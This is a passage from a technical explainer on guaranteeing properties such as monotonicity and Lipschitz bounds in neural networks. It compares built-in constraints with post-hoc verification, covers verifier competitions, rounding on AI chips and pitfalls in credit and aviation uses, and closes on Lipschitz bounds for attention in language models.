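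The other theorem limits every layer explicitly and needs only d + 3 units per layer. The first d units carry the input forward, two hold the values being compared, and one stores an earlier result. The network works through the linear pieces of the target one after another, so complicated functions need great depth. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) noted that no one had proved universality for Lipschitz networks of a fixed depth, and neither of these theorems proves it.

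### What the theorems leave out

No architecture can approximate every Lipschitz function of many inputs with a small network. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, a grid with spacing 0.1 has about 26 billion points. Suppose each point is assigned the value 0.05 or −0.05. Different points are at least 0.1 apart, so for every choice of signs there is a 1-Lipschitz function that takes these values. An approximation with an error below 0.05 has the correct sign at every grid point. A network that can approximate all of these functions must therefore store at least one bit per point in its weights, or about 26 billion bits, whether or not it has constraints. Networks of practical size work only because the functions people want to learn are much simpler than the worst case.

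The theorems also don't show that training will succeed. Sartor and colleagues warn that their networks may not be easy to train, and their proof relies on very large weights, which make units flat almost everywhere.

In Anil and colleagues' experiments with cone-shaped functions, only the networks that sorted whole layers reached the perfect score of 1, although a longer series of pairwise sorts can also sort a whole layer. Three-layer networks that sorted pairs scored 0.87 with 128 inputs and 0.72 with 512.

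To find the cause of a poor fit, a designer can train the constrained network on data from a known function that satisfies the same constraint. Any error on the training data must then come from the network's size or from training. *Structure-Preserving Reconstruction of Convex Lipschitz Functionals on Hilbert Spaces from Finite Samples* uses this set-up, training a convex network with 81,402 parameters on data from a random convex network with 252,001. If different starting weights remove the error, as they did for Hoedt and Klambauer's ICNNs on image data, training was the cause. If only a larger network removes it, the first one was probably too small.

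### When a restriction reduces overfitting

Limits on what a network can represent also limit how much noise it can fit. Suppose a lender estimates the default rates of two groups of applicants, and the group with more missed payments should have the higher rate. Both estimates have random error with the same standard deviation. If the estimates are in the wrong order, a monotone model replaces both with their average.

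If the true rates are equal, the constraint lowers the expected squared error by a quarter. If they are far apart in the expected order, the estimates rarely come out in the wrong order, so the constraint has almost no effect. If the true rates are in the opposite order, the monotone model is still more accurate on average as long as they differ by less than about 1.2σ.

With 400 applicants in each group and default rates near 10%, σ is 1.5 percentage points, so the constraint helps even when the true rates are reversed by up to about 1.8 points. With 40,000 in each group, the limit is 0.18 points. More data therefore reduces the benefit of a correct constraint and makes a wrong one more harmful.

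Monotonicity constrains the fit less when there are many inputs, because it directly orders two applicants only if one is at least as good as the other on every input. If 20 inputs were independent, this would hold for about one pair in 524,000. Real inputs are correlated, so more pairs are comparable, but Mikulincer and Reichman's construction shows that a monotone network can fit any scores, even pure noise, for a set of applicants no two of whom are comparable.

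## When is it better to build a property in than to verify it afterwards?

Building a property in is usually better if a suitable architecture exists and engineers will retrain the network often. Verification is more useful for a network that already exists, and for properties that no standard architecture guarantees, such as a limit on the output in one part of the input space. Depending on the network and the property, a verifier may find a proof in seconds or run for hours without an answer.

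### How a verifier works

A verifier's search for a proof or a counterexample is easy to follow by hand on the small network from the first section, with its negative output weight:

y = h₁ − 0.5·h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂).

An activation pattern is a list of which hidden units are active. Two of the four patterns violate monotonicity: the slopes are (1.5, −0.5) when both units are active and (−0.5, −1.5) when only h₂ is. These patterns matter only if some input in the stated range produces them. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, both patterns occur. At x₁ = 1, for example, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers y from 0.5 to 0. But if x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and −0.5, x₁ + 3x₂ is at most −0.5, so h₂ is never active and the network is monotone over that range.

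Forty hidden units would allow up to 2⁴⁰ patterns, about 1.1 trillion, so instead of checking each one, verifiers can use methods such as mixed-integer programming. This gives each unit an on/off switch δ, as in the exact planning problems for ordinary networks. The slope of y in x₂ is then δ₁ − 1.5δ₂, and a solver looks for its minimum. Over the square from 0 to 1, the minimum is −1.5, which disproves monotonicity. Over the second range it is 0, so y never falls there as x₂ rises.

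Bound propagation is faster but less exact. It starts with the range of each input and works out a range for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. For these inputs, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at least 0, so y is at most 2. This bound is much too high because h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where h₂ is 4.

Better verifiers carry linear functions of the inputs through the network instead of fixed ranges. The sum inside h₁ lies between −1 and 2, and over that range ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (2, 2). This gives h₁ ≤ ⅔(2x₁ + x₂). Since h₂ equals x₁ + 3x₂ on the square,

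y ≤ ⅔(2x₁ + x₂) − ½(x₁ + 3x₂) = ⅚(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.83.

This is still above 0.6, so the verifier splits the square at x₁ = 0.5. On the right half, h₁ is always active and y equals 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1, which is at most 0.5. On the left half, the sum inside h₁ is at most 1, and a new straight line gives y ≤ 0.5x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.25. Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

Researchers call this method branch and bound. A verifier can split the input range, as here, or treat a unit's active and inactive states as separate cases. It continues until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. The review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes branch and bound as a framework that unites several earlier verification techniques.

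### Why some proofs take so long

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying a ReLU network against linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. In *Lipschitz Regularity of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

Verification is this hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true (1) or false (0) for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c", is true. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can use one such unit per clause and output 1 minus their sum, which reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Two more units per variable can rule out values between 0 and 1 by requiring ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5) to equal 0, since this expression is zero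 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can always determine whether some input meets both conditions can therefore solve 3-SAT.

These results concern the hardest cases. A yearly competition for verifiers includes 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. In 2025, three tools solved all of them (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

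### What verifiers can handle

In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), researchers submit networks with properties to check, and the organisers run each tool on machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each check. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew. There were 16 regular benchmarks, chosen by a vote of the teams, and 9 extended ones. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

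A tool called α,β-CROWN won both times. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 of 2,699 regular checks in 2025 (about 95%) and 3,164 of 3,373 in 2026 (about 94%). A check counts as solved if the tool finds either a proof or a counterexample. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters per network | Checks | Solved, 2025 | Solved, 2026 |
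|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% | 100% |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 100% | 100% |
| Power-grid operation | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% | 80.0% |

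Verifiers have improved a lot on small networks. When researchers first ran the ACAS Xu checks, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 checks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 62.5% of the checks on two transformers with fewer than 80,000 each. The percentages also depend on which checks the organisers include. For CIFAR-100, they left out images that a quick method could verify, so a verifier would solve a larger share of randomly chosen images.

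Most of the properties are local, so a proof covers only inputs near one example. The monotonicity checks for the aircraft components, for instance, start from one set of sensor readings and shift some of them by 5% to 20%. Monotonicity is also awkward to state because it compares the network's outputs for two inputs, and the competition's older property format, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no way to express applying the same network twice. Version 2.0 does, and the 2026 competition added 50 monotonicity checks on collision-avoidance networks.

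Verifying a whole test set can take weeks. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to check 10,000 images on each classifier, and it left 2,994 of the 60,000 checks undecided. Run one after another, the undecided checks alone would take about 35 days. A Lipschitz-bounded classifier needs one pass through the network to certify an image.

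### Can an auditor trust the verifier?

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one for the winner. An auditor can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect.

Some verdicts depend on rounding, because a counterexample that barely breaks a limit on one processor may satisfy it on another. When the 2025 organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. These increases match the number of proofs each tool had reported on a benchmark where every property was deliberately false. For 2026, the organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples but acknowledged that borderline cases can still depend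 on how a program does arithmetic.

The auditor must also know exactly what the verifier proved. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that the old VNN-LIB format had no precise syntax or semantics and relied on a network file format whose meaning is informal and keeps changing. Two tools could therefore interpret the same property differently.

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, shows why independent checks matter. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 regular checks with no recorded wrong answers, which is a strong result but not proof that the program is correct. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. An auditor would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

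### Predicting an aircraft's braking distance

A neural network can estimate an aircraft's braking distance from conditions such as the state of its brakes. The estimate should not get shorter when a brake is in worse condition, or a crew could choose a runway that is too short. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) studies such a network and calls the verification of monotonicity "of paramount interest from a safety perspective".

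An engineer who learns only that a network is not monotonic doesn't know whether it fails almost everywhere or only in a small region. Vidot and colleagues therefore used mixed-integer programming to find lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails, which they call the non-monotonic space coverage. Their method also works with discrete inputs, and an engineer can refine the analysis until the two bounds are close enough.

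The two-unit network shows how such bounds can work. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the required property is that y never falls when x₂ rises. If the input square is divided into four equal parts, h₂ is active throughout the top right part, so the property fails everywhere in it. In the bottom left part, h₂ is inactive and the property holds. The other two parts are mixed. The property therefore fails on at least 25% and at most 75% of the square. With 16 parts, the bounds are 37.5% and 62.5%, and with 64 they are 43.75% and 56.25%. The true share is 50%.

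The upper bound is more useful for safety because the network is proved monotone on the rest of the input space. An engineer could use the network only in that proved region and keep a conventional calculation elsewhere. But even a small unproved region can contain a large share of actual landings, so the engineer also has to know which conditions it covers.

A network that is monotone by construction would make this analysis unnecessary. Verification is still useful if the network already exists or if a constrained one would predict distances less accurately. In the later journal version, *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) write that future regulations may make formal verification of such properties mandatory.

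In a 2023 project, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied these methods to a network that estimates how long an aircraft's bearings will last. They concluded that formal methods can support several certification objectives, including robustness, but that the tools must handle larger networks. The braking-distance problem has remained a test case, for example in Caterina Urban's 2025 talk at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*. Hypersafety properties, such as monotonicity, compare several runs of a program.

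### Between building in and verifying

Some methods alternate training with verification. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Liu, Han and colleagues train a network with a penalty on negative slopes, then use mixed-integer programming to check whether any remain. If the check fails, they increase the penalty and train again. Slopes in a deep network depend on products of the units' on/off states, which are difficult for the solver, so the researchers divide the network into two-layer blocks and verify each one. If every block is monotone, so is the network. This method allows weights of either sign. Equifax's credit-scoring network uses a similar cycle with a check that takes much less computation.

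Sivaraman and colleagues, whose run-time correction appears in the first section, also use counterexamples during training. They use a solver to look for inputs near the training examples where the network violates monotonicity, and add any it finds to the training data with corrected targets. This steers the network towards monotonicity, but only the run-time correction guarantees it.

For Lipschitz bounds, LipSDP (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) analyses the weights of a trained network together instead of multiplying the norms of its layers. It uses the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. For a network with one hidden layer, weight matrix W and a column v of output weights, the squared Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of

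Wᵀ T (2T − vvᵀ)⁻¹ T W.

Here T is a diagonal matrix with one positive number per hidden unit, and 2T − vvᵀ must be positive definite (symmetric with only positive eigenvalues). A solver chooses T to minimize the bound. For the two-unit network, T = diag(1, 0.5) gives the matrix with rows (4.5, 1) and (1, 3), whose spectral norm is 5. The bound is therefore √5 ≈ 2.236, which equals the true constant, whereas the product of the layer norms is 4.045. LipSDP isn't always exact, and it becomes slow for large networks. The SLL layers used in some image classifiers build a similar condition into the architecture.

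A designer can also choose an architecture that makes later verification easy. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses the difference of two monotone functions, g(x) − h(x). If the inputs lie in a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, the output must lie between

g(a) − h(b) and g(b) − h(a).

Two passes through the network give both limits. The network itself need not be monotone. For example, a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 is the difference of two rising functions. But the limits can be loose. In this example they are at least 2 apart, the sum of the rise and the fall, although the output varies by only 1. In the paper, the network is therefore trained to keep the limits close together.

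### Comparing the two approaches

| | By construction | Post-hoc verification |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | All inputs | The stated range, often the neighbourhood of one example |
| Effect of retraining | The property still holds | The new weights need a new proof |
| Range of properties | Few, mainly monotonicity, convexity and Lipschitz bounds | Many, including limits that apply only in part of the input space |
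| Computation | Little for sign constraints, more for orthogonal layers | From less than a second to no answer after hours |
| Accuracy | Lower if the architecture excludes good functions | Unchanged by the proof, though training for easy verification can lower it |
| What an auditor must trust | The theorem, the check of the weights and the program that runs the network | The verifier, the statement of the property and the program that runs the network |

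A credit score with 20 monotone inputs is a good candidate for building the property in. If the lender retrains it every month, verification could require 240 proofs a year, and any of them might fail or time out. If the network is built with non-negative weights, one pass through them after each retraining is enough. The loss of accuracy is often small, as Alif and Afrin found for their monotone networks.

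Rounding also causes less trouble when monotonicity is built in through non-negative weights and ReLU. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network stays monotone on a real computer, provided that the program always adds the terms in the same order.

For image classifiers, the better method depends on the threat. One of the six classifiers in the 2026 competition has a clean accuracy of 83.5%, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the test images keep their correct class even if every value changes by up to 2 grey levels. A Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 0.43 to cover all such changes, and LipNeXt, when trained without generated data, certified only 43.3% of images at a radius of 0.42. LipNeXt is the better choice if the threat is Euclidean or if each new image needs a certificate immediately.

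Verification suits a rule such as "if these sensor readings are in this range, the predicted life of the part must be below this limit". The competition's tests on aircraft components include such rules. A designer can also build in monotonicity and verify such limits afterwards. If the network's output never decreases when an input increases, its highest output over a box of inputs is at the corner where every input is largest, so a single evaluation there shows whether the output stays below the limit throughout the box.

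### Proving that a system stays safe

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, by Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, applies this idea to systems that change over time, such as road traffic. The task is to prove that the system can never reach an unsafe state. A barrier certificate is a function B that is below a threshold at every starting state and above it at every unsafe state. No step of the system may take B from at or below the threshold to above it. B therefore never rises above the threshold, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

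Checking an ordinary function B at every possible state is difficult. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* makes B a network that is monotone by construction and divides the states into boxes. In the simplest version, three kinds of checks are enough:

1. B is at or below the threshold at the highest corner of every box of starting states.
2. B is above the threshold at the lowest corner of every box that contains unsafe states.
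3. If B is at or below the threshold at a box's lowest corner, the next state from its highest corner is also at or below the threshold, even with the highest possible input.

The third check covers every state in the box because the system is monotone too. If B is at or below the threshold somewhere in the box, B is also at or below the threshold at the lowest corner, so the check applies. No state in the box can lead to a higher state than the highest corner does.

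Suppose a road holds between 0 and 50 cars. Each minute, 80% of the cars stay and up to 6 new ones arrive. The road starts with at most 5 cars, and more than 40 is unsafe. Let B be the number of cars, with a threshold of 34.5, and split the range into the boxes 0 to 5, 5 to 35 and 35 to 50. From 5 cars, there are at most 10 a minute later, and from 35 there are at most 34. The last box starts above the threshold, so the third check doesn't apply to it. These calculations prove that the road never becomes unsafe.

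In real problems, a program trains the neural network to pass the checks and gets the next states from a simulator. The largest test was a system of coupled oscillators with 13,659 state variables, based on a power grid model. The program certified it in 787 seconds with 13,666 simulator samples. A traffic network with 1,000 state variables took 542 seconds and 151,001 samples.

Two earlier methods that did not use monotonicity were slow or failed to finish on much smaller systems. On a model of interacting populations with two state variables, they took 48 and 86 seconds, while the new method took 5. With three variables, neither earlier method finished within 12 hours, while the new one took 6 seconds. The comparison shows how much using monotonicity helps, but the earlier methods also apply to systems that are not monotonic.

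The certificate depends on several assumptions:

- The system must be monotone, so that higher states and inputs never lead to lower next states. The method takes this from knowledge of the system and doesn't prove it.
- Any state that is at least as high as an unsafe one in every variable must also be unsafe. This suits limits on congestion but not a tank that must neither overflow nor run dry.
- The program must be able to query the simulator at any state and input, and the simulator must match the real system.
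- Training must reach a loss of exactly zero. Otherwise the program returns no certificate, even if the system is safe.

If the number of boxes doesn't grow with the system, the number of simulator samples grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. One can represent a system that isn't monotone within a larger monotone one by separating the influences that raise each variable from those that lower it. The bounds can then be loose, as they are for a difference of two monotone functions, so a safe system may fail the checks.

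## How can a guarantee hold and the system still fail?

A guarantee by construction is a theorem about a mathematical function. The system that a lender or a hospital runs also depends on a processor that rounds numbers, a database that supplies the inputs, and someone's choice of which property to require. Any of these can cause a wrong result even if the theorem is true.

### Rounding on AI chips

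Proofs of monotonicity assume exact arithmetic, but processors round their results. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged.

On ordinary processors, which follow the IEEE 754 arithmetic standard, networks with non-negative weights stay monotone despite rounding. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (Mikaitis, 2023) proves monotonicity for sums added in a fixed order.

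The matrix units that make AI chips fast don't always follow the standard. Mikaitis used those of an Nvidia A100 to add eight ones to a large number:

| Large number | Exact sum | Sum on the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 33,554,430 | 33,554,438 | 33,554,436 |
| 33,554,432 | 33,554,440 | 33,554,432 |

Raising one term by 2, to 2²⁵, lowered the sum by 4. The unit aligns all the terms with the largest one and drops any digits too small to keep. Once the largest term reaches 2²⁵, the smallest amount the unit can keep doubles from 1 to 2, so it drops all eight ones.

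So a network with non-negative weights can lose its monotonicity on such a chip. The drop is about a ten-millionth of the sum, so it matters mainly for scores right at a cutoff. Mikaitis suggests that chip makers could prevent the drop by clearing the extra digits whenever a sum passes a power of two. A lender can avoid it by running the network in standard arithmetic with a fixed order of additions, which is practical for a small network.

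A test on one chip doesn't show how another will behave. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) found that results differ between generations of Nvidia chips. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) reports that no software setting can make the results match across devices. The AMD MI100, for instance, adds the products of 16-bit numbers exactly in groups of two or four and rounds once per group, which keeps the sum monotone by Mikaitis's proof.

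### Certificates that rounding can break

Rounding breaks Lipschitz bounds. Rounding to whole numbers turns 0.499 into 0 and 0.501 into 1, so a difference of 0.002 becomes a difference of 1. A network in 32-bit arithmetic makes similar jumps on a much smaller scale.

The program that computes the certificates also rounds, which can make it overstate the radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports inputs that lie within the certified radius but change the prediction. Its remedy is interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up.

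*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proves its code correct. The proof covers both the calculation of the Lipschitz bounds and the comparison of each margin with them. If the program certifies an output, no perturbation within the certified radius can change the predicted class, as long as the network runs in exact arithmetic. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and accounts for any digits it drops. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and the proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices.

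While building it, they found three errors in an earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson:

- A safeguard against division by zero made the Lipschitz bounds too low for layers with small weights. On a digit classifier with rescaled weights, the program reported a CRA of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found perturbations of that size that changed the prediction for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of them certified.
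- The program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies on the boundary between classes.
- Rounding could produce a Lipschitz bound of zero for a network with extremely small weights, so every output passed.

The earlier program also used power iteration, which approaches a norm from below, so its bounds could be too low even without these errors. The verified certifier uses Gram iteration instead. The certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per output, but it must first compute the Lipschitz bounds, which took 17 minutes to 19 hours per network.

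One gap remained because real networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) searched for false certificates from the verified program and, on normally trained networks, found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. None affected a test image at the usual radius. Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights to enlarge its rounding errors while barely changing its accuracy. The program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

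Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin:

margin > L · ε + R,

where L bounds how fast the margin can change, ε is the radius, and R bounds the effect of rounding at the input and everywhere within the radius. Running the network once more in 64-bit arithmetic shows how large the rounding errors really are and allows a smaller R. The table shows the CRA for the same three networks, and the time needed for the Lipschitz bounds.

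| Data set (radius) | CRA, rounding ignored | CRA, rounding included | CRA, rounding measured | Time, Tobler and colleagues | Time, Murray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, MNIST (0.3) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 17 minutes | 5.5 seconds |
| Clothing, Fashion MNIST (0.25) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 20 minutes | 10.3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 (0.141) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |

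With the correction, the method certifies only slightly fewer inputs, except on CIFAR-10, where the drop is larger. It certifies no fewer if the network runs in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it can't certify any. That could be a problem for designs such as LipNeXt if they run in the 16-bit format they train in.

Murray's proof assumes standard arithmetic, which AI chips may not provide. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that the order and precision of operations on the machine that runs a network can change its behaviour in ways that verifiers miss. The networks they built to exploit this misled every verifier they tested.

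### Codes that look like numbers

Suppose a score must never fall as the months since the last delinquency increase, and the database stores 999 when the record is missing. The network then treats a missing record as a delinquency 83 years ago. If each month adds one point, a missing record adds 999 points, compared with 82 for a delinquency 82 months ago.

An unconstrained network could learn from the data that 999 is a code rather than an ordinary value. A monotone network must score 999 at least as high as 82, even if people with missing records default more often, so training can't correct the error. That order makes sense if the code means "never delinquent" but not if it means "file not found".

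Such codes are common in credit data. The online lender Prosper's list of data fields, *TransUnion Credit Bureau Values*, gives a valid range of 0 to 82 for the number of months since a lender last wrote off one of the applicant's debts. The special values are −1, −2, −6 and 999, so a monotone network would rank the three negative codes below a write-off this month and 999 above the oldest write-off. Experian's *Attributes Detailed Documentation* uses −999 as the default for the age of a credit file, so a monotone network would rank a file of unknown age below a brand-new one.

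The usual remedy is to replace the code for a missing value with a fixed valid number and add a yes-or-no input for "missing" that has no sign constraint. The network stays monotone among known records and learns from the data how to score missing ones. Lattice calibrators can do the same. OpenML, a site for sharing data sets, recodes the special values −9, −8 and −7 as missing in a public set of home-equity loan data. Even when missing values are handled separately, monotonicity doesn't limit the difference between a missing record and a known one, so an applicant with a bad record might gain by keeping it out of the file.

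### Two features from one quantity

A network can be monotone in every feature it receives but not in the raw data behind them. A list of credit attributes on the Federal Reserve's website includes both a person's total credit limit and the percentage of that limit in use. Suppose a score starts at 700 and loses 2 points for each percent in use and 5 points for each $1,000 of credit limit, because a larger limit lets the person run up more debt. Someone who owes $2,000 gets these scores:

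| Credit limit | Share in use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 50% | 580 |
| $10,000 | 20% | 610 |
| $40,000 | 5% | 490 |

The score is monotone in both features, but for a fixed debt it rises and then falls as the credit limit grows. If the lender wanted a higher limit never to hurt a borrower whose debt stays the same, the model does not meet that requirement.

Trends cause the same problem. Suppose a risk score is the average card use over two months plus the rise from the first month to the second. Use of 30% in the first month and 60% in the second gives 45 + 30 = 75, while 60% in both months gives 60 + 0 = 60. Borrowing more in the first month lowers the score.

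In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan allows only features that never fall when any month's use rises. This rules out trends, which can help with prediction, so a lender may prefer to keep them and accept a weaker guarantee.

### When the required property is wrong

A monotonic network enforces a wrong direction as strictly as a right one. Koklev's test with reversed directions shows how much a wrong direction can reduce accuracy, and a similar comparison on held-out data can reveal a mistake before the network is used.

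Other directions hold over only part of an input's range. Suppose a hospital requires that predicted risk never fall as a patient's temperature rises. That works for fevers, but the network must also rate a patient at 33 °C as no more at risk than one at 37 °C. If the true risks are 30% and 5%, the prediction must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points for one of them. The designer can leave temperature unconstrained or split it at 37 °C into two inputs with opposite directions, as Equifax did with card use.

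A monotonic constraint can also have the right direction when the other inputs are fixed, but mislead people when inputs change together. The scorecard from the credit section deducts 2 points for each percent of the card limit in use and 5 points for each year the oldest account is short of ten. Suppose an applicant repays and closes their oldest card, which is six years old, and their card use falls from 40% to 30%. They gain 20 points for the lower card use. If the model counts only open accounts and their next oldest is one year old, they also lose 25 points for account age. Their score drops by 5 points after a repayment, even though it is monotone in both inputs.

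If the lender wants repayment never to lower the score, it has to require that directly, for example by including closed accounts when it calculates the age of the credit history.

### Accurate answers and unfamiliar inputs

Monotonicity, convexity and Lipschitz bounds don't require a model's output to be right. A function that gives every applicant a score of 600 is monotone, convex and Lipschitz with constant 0. A classifier that always outputs "cat" has an unlimited certified radius for every image. Similarly, the best plan under a convex model can be a poor one for the real building.

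Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier certified 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but only 35.95% of the images were both certified and correctly classified, so about 22% of its certificates were for wrong answers.

A bounded slope limits how far a network's prediction can move on inputs unlike the training data, but the true value may move further. Suppose a network predicts 500 hours of remaining life for a machine part in its training data, and the true figure is 510. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 20 hours per unit of distance, its prediction for a part 3 units away must lie between 440 and 560 hours. This rules out a prediction of 50,000 hours. But if that part has a crack and will last only 50 hours, the prediction is at least 390 hours too high.

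Limiting the error also requires a bound on how fast the true function changes. If the true life also changes by at most 20 hours per unit, the error is at most 10 + 3 · (20 + 20) = 130 hours. Engineers sometimes know such a bound from physics, but lenders rarely have one for default risk.

A classifier's certified radius can grow with distance from the training data. The function f(x) = x has Lipschitz constant 1, and its sign can separate two classes. At x = 1,000 it gives a certified radius of 1,000, even if every training example lies between −1 and 1. A large radius is therefore no evidence that an input resembles the training data.

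Monotonicity guarantees even less outside the training range. An applicant with a higher income than anyone in the data can't score below an otherwise identical applicant with the highest income in the data, but can score higher by any amount.

### Checks before accepting a network

Proofs about the network cover only part of this, so reviewers also need tests of the data and the surrounding software. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, for example, combined formal methods with statistical ones to assess data quality as well as the network. Someone accepting a constrained network can check for the failures above as follows:

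- Raise each monotone input in small steps on the chip and in the number format that the system will use, and look for falls in the output.
- For certified classifiers, compute the norms with a method that approaches them from above, and include rounding errors in the required margin. Test the certifier on tied scores, which it should reject.
- List every special code in the data, and score a record containing each one.
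- Change one raw quantity at a time, recompute all the features that depend on it, and see which way the score moves.
- Ask for a reason for each required direction and the range over which it holds. Retrain without that constraint, and investigate if accuracy on held-out data improves clearly.
- Score realistic changes that affect several inputs at once, such as repaying a loan and closing the account.
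- Compare the network's accuracy on recent cases with that of an unconstrained network and of a constant prediction.
- Measure how far new inputs are from the training data, and send the most unusual ones to a person.

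## Can language models be built with such guarantees?

Researchers have built language models with Lipschitz bounds, but on general text the models with tight bounds predict poorly, and the accurate ones have bounds far too high to guarantee anything useful. Monotonicity is easy to build into a formula that combines a language model's judgements into a score, but the guarantee then covers only the formula, not the judgements.

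A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Most language models are transformers, which update these lists with attention layers. In an attention layer, each token's new value is a weighted average over the tokens in the text, with weights that depend on those tokens.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

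If each token is a single number xᵢ, its new value is

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ),

where a is a learned number and the weights for each token add up to 1. Real models use vectors and dot products instead of single numbers. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

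Suppose a = 1 and a text has three tokens with values 0, r and −r. The first token gives all three the same weight, so its new value is 0. Raising its old value slightly above 0 shifts weight from −r to r, and the new value rises with slope (1 + 2r²)/3. The slope is 1 for r = 1, 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100, so no fixed limit on the slope holds for every r. At r = 10, raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its new value from 0 to 5.8.

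The problem is that the attention weights depend on the tokens' values and then multiply those same values. The softmax, the step that turns dot products into weights, does not cause it. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2.

### Ways to bound attention

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, so tokens whose vectors are far away get almost no weight. In the example, with weights proportional to exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²), the slope at 0 never exceeds 1.65, whatever r is. For a whole text of N tokens, their Lipschitz bound still grows roughly like √N · log N when changes are measured in Euclidean distance.

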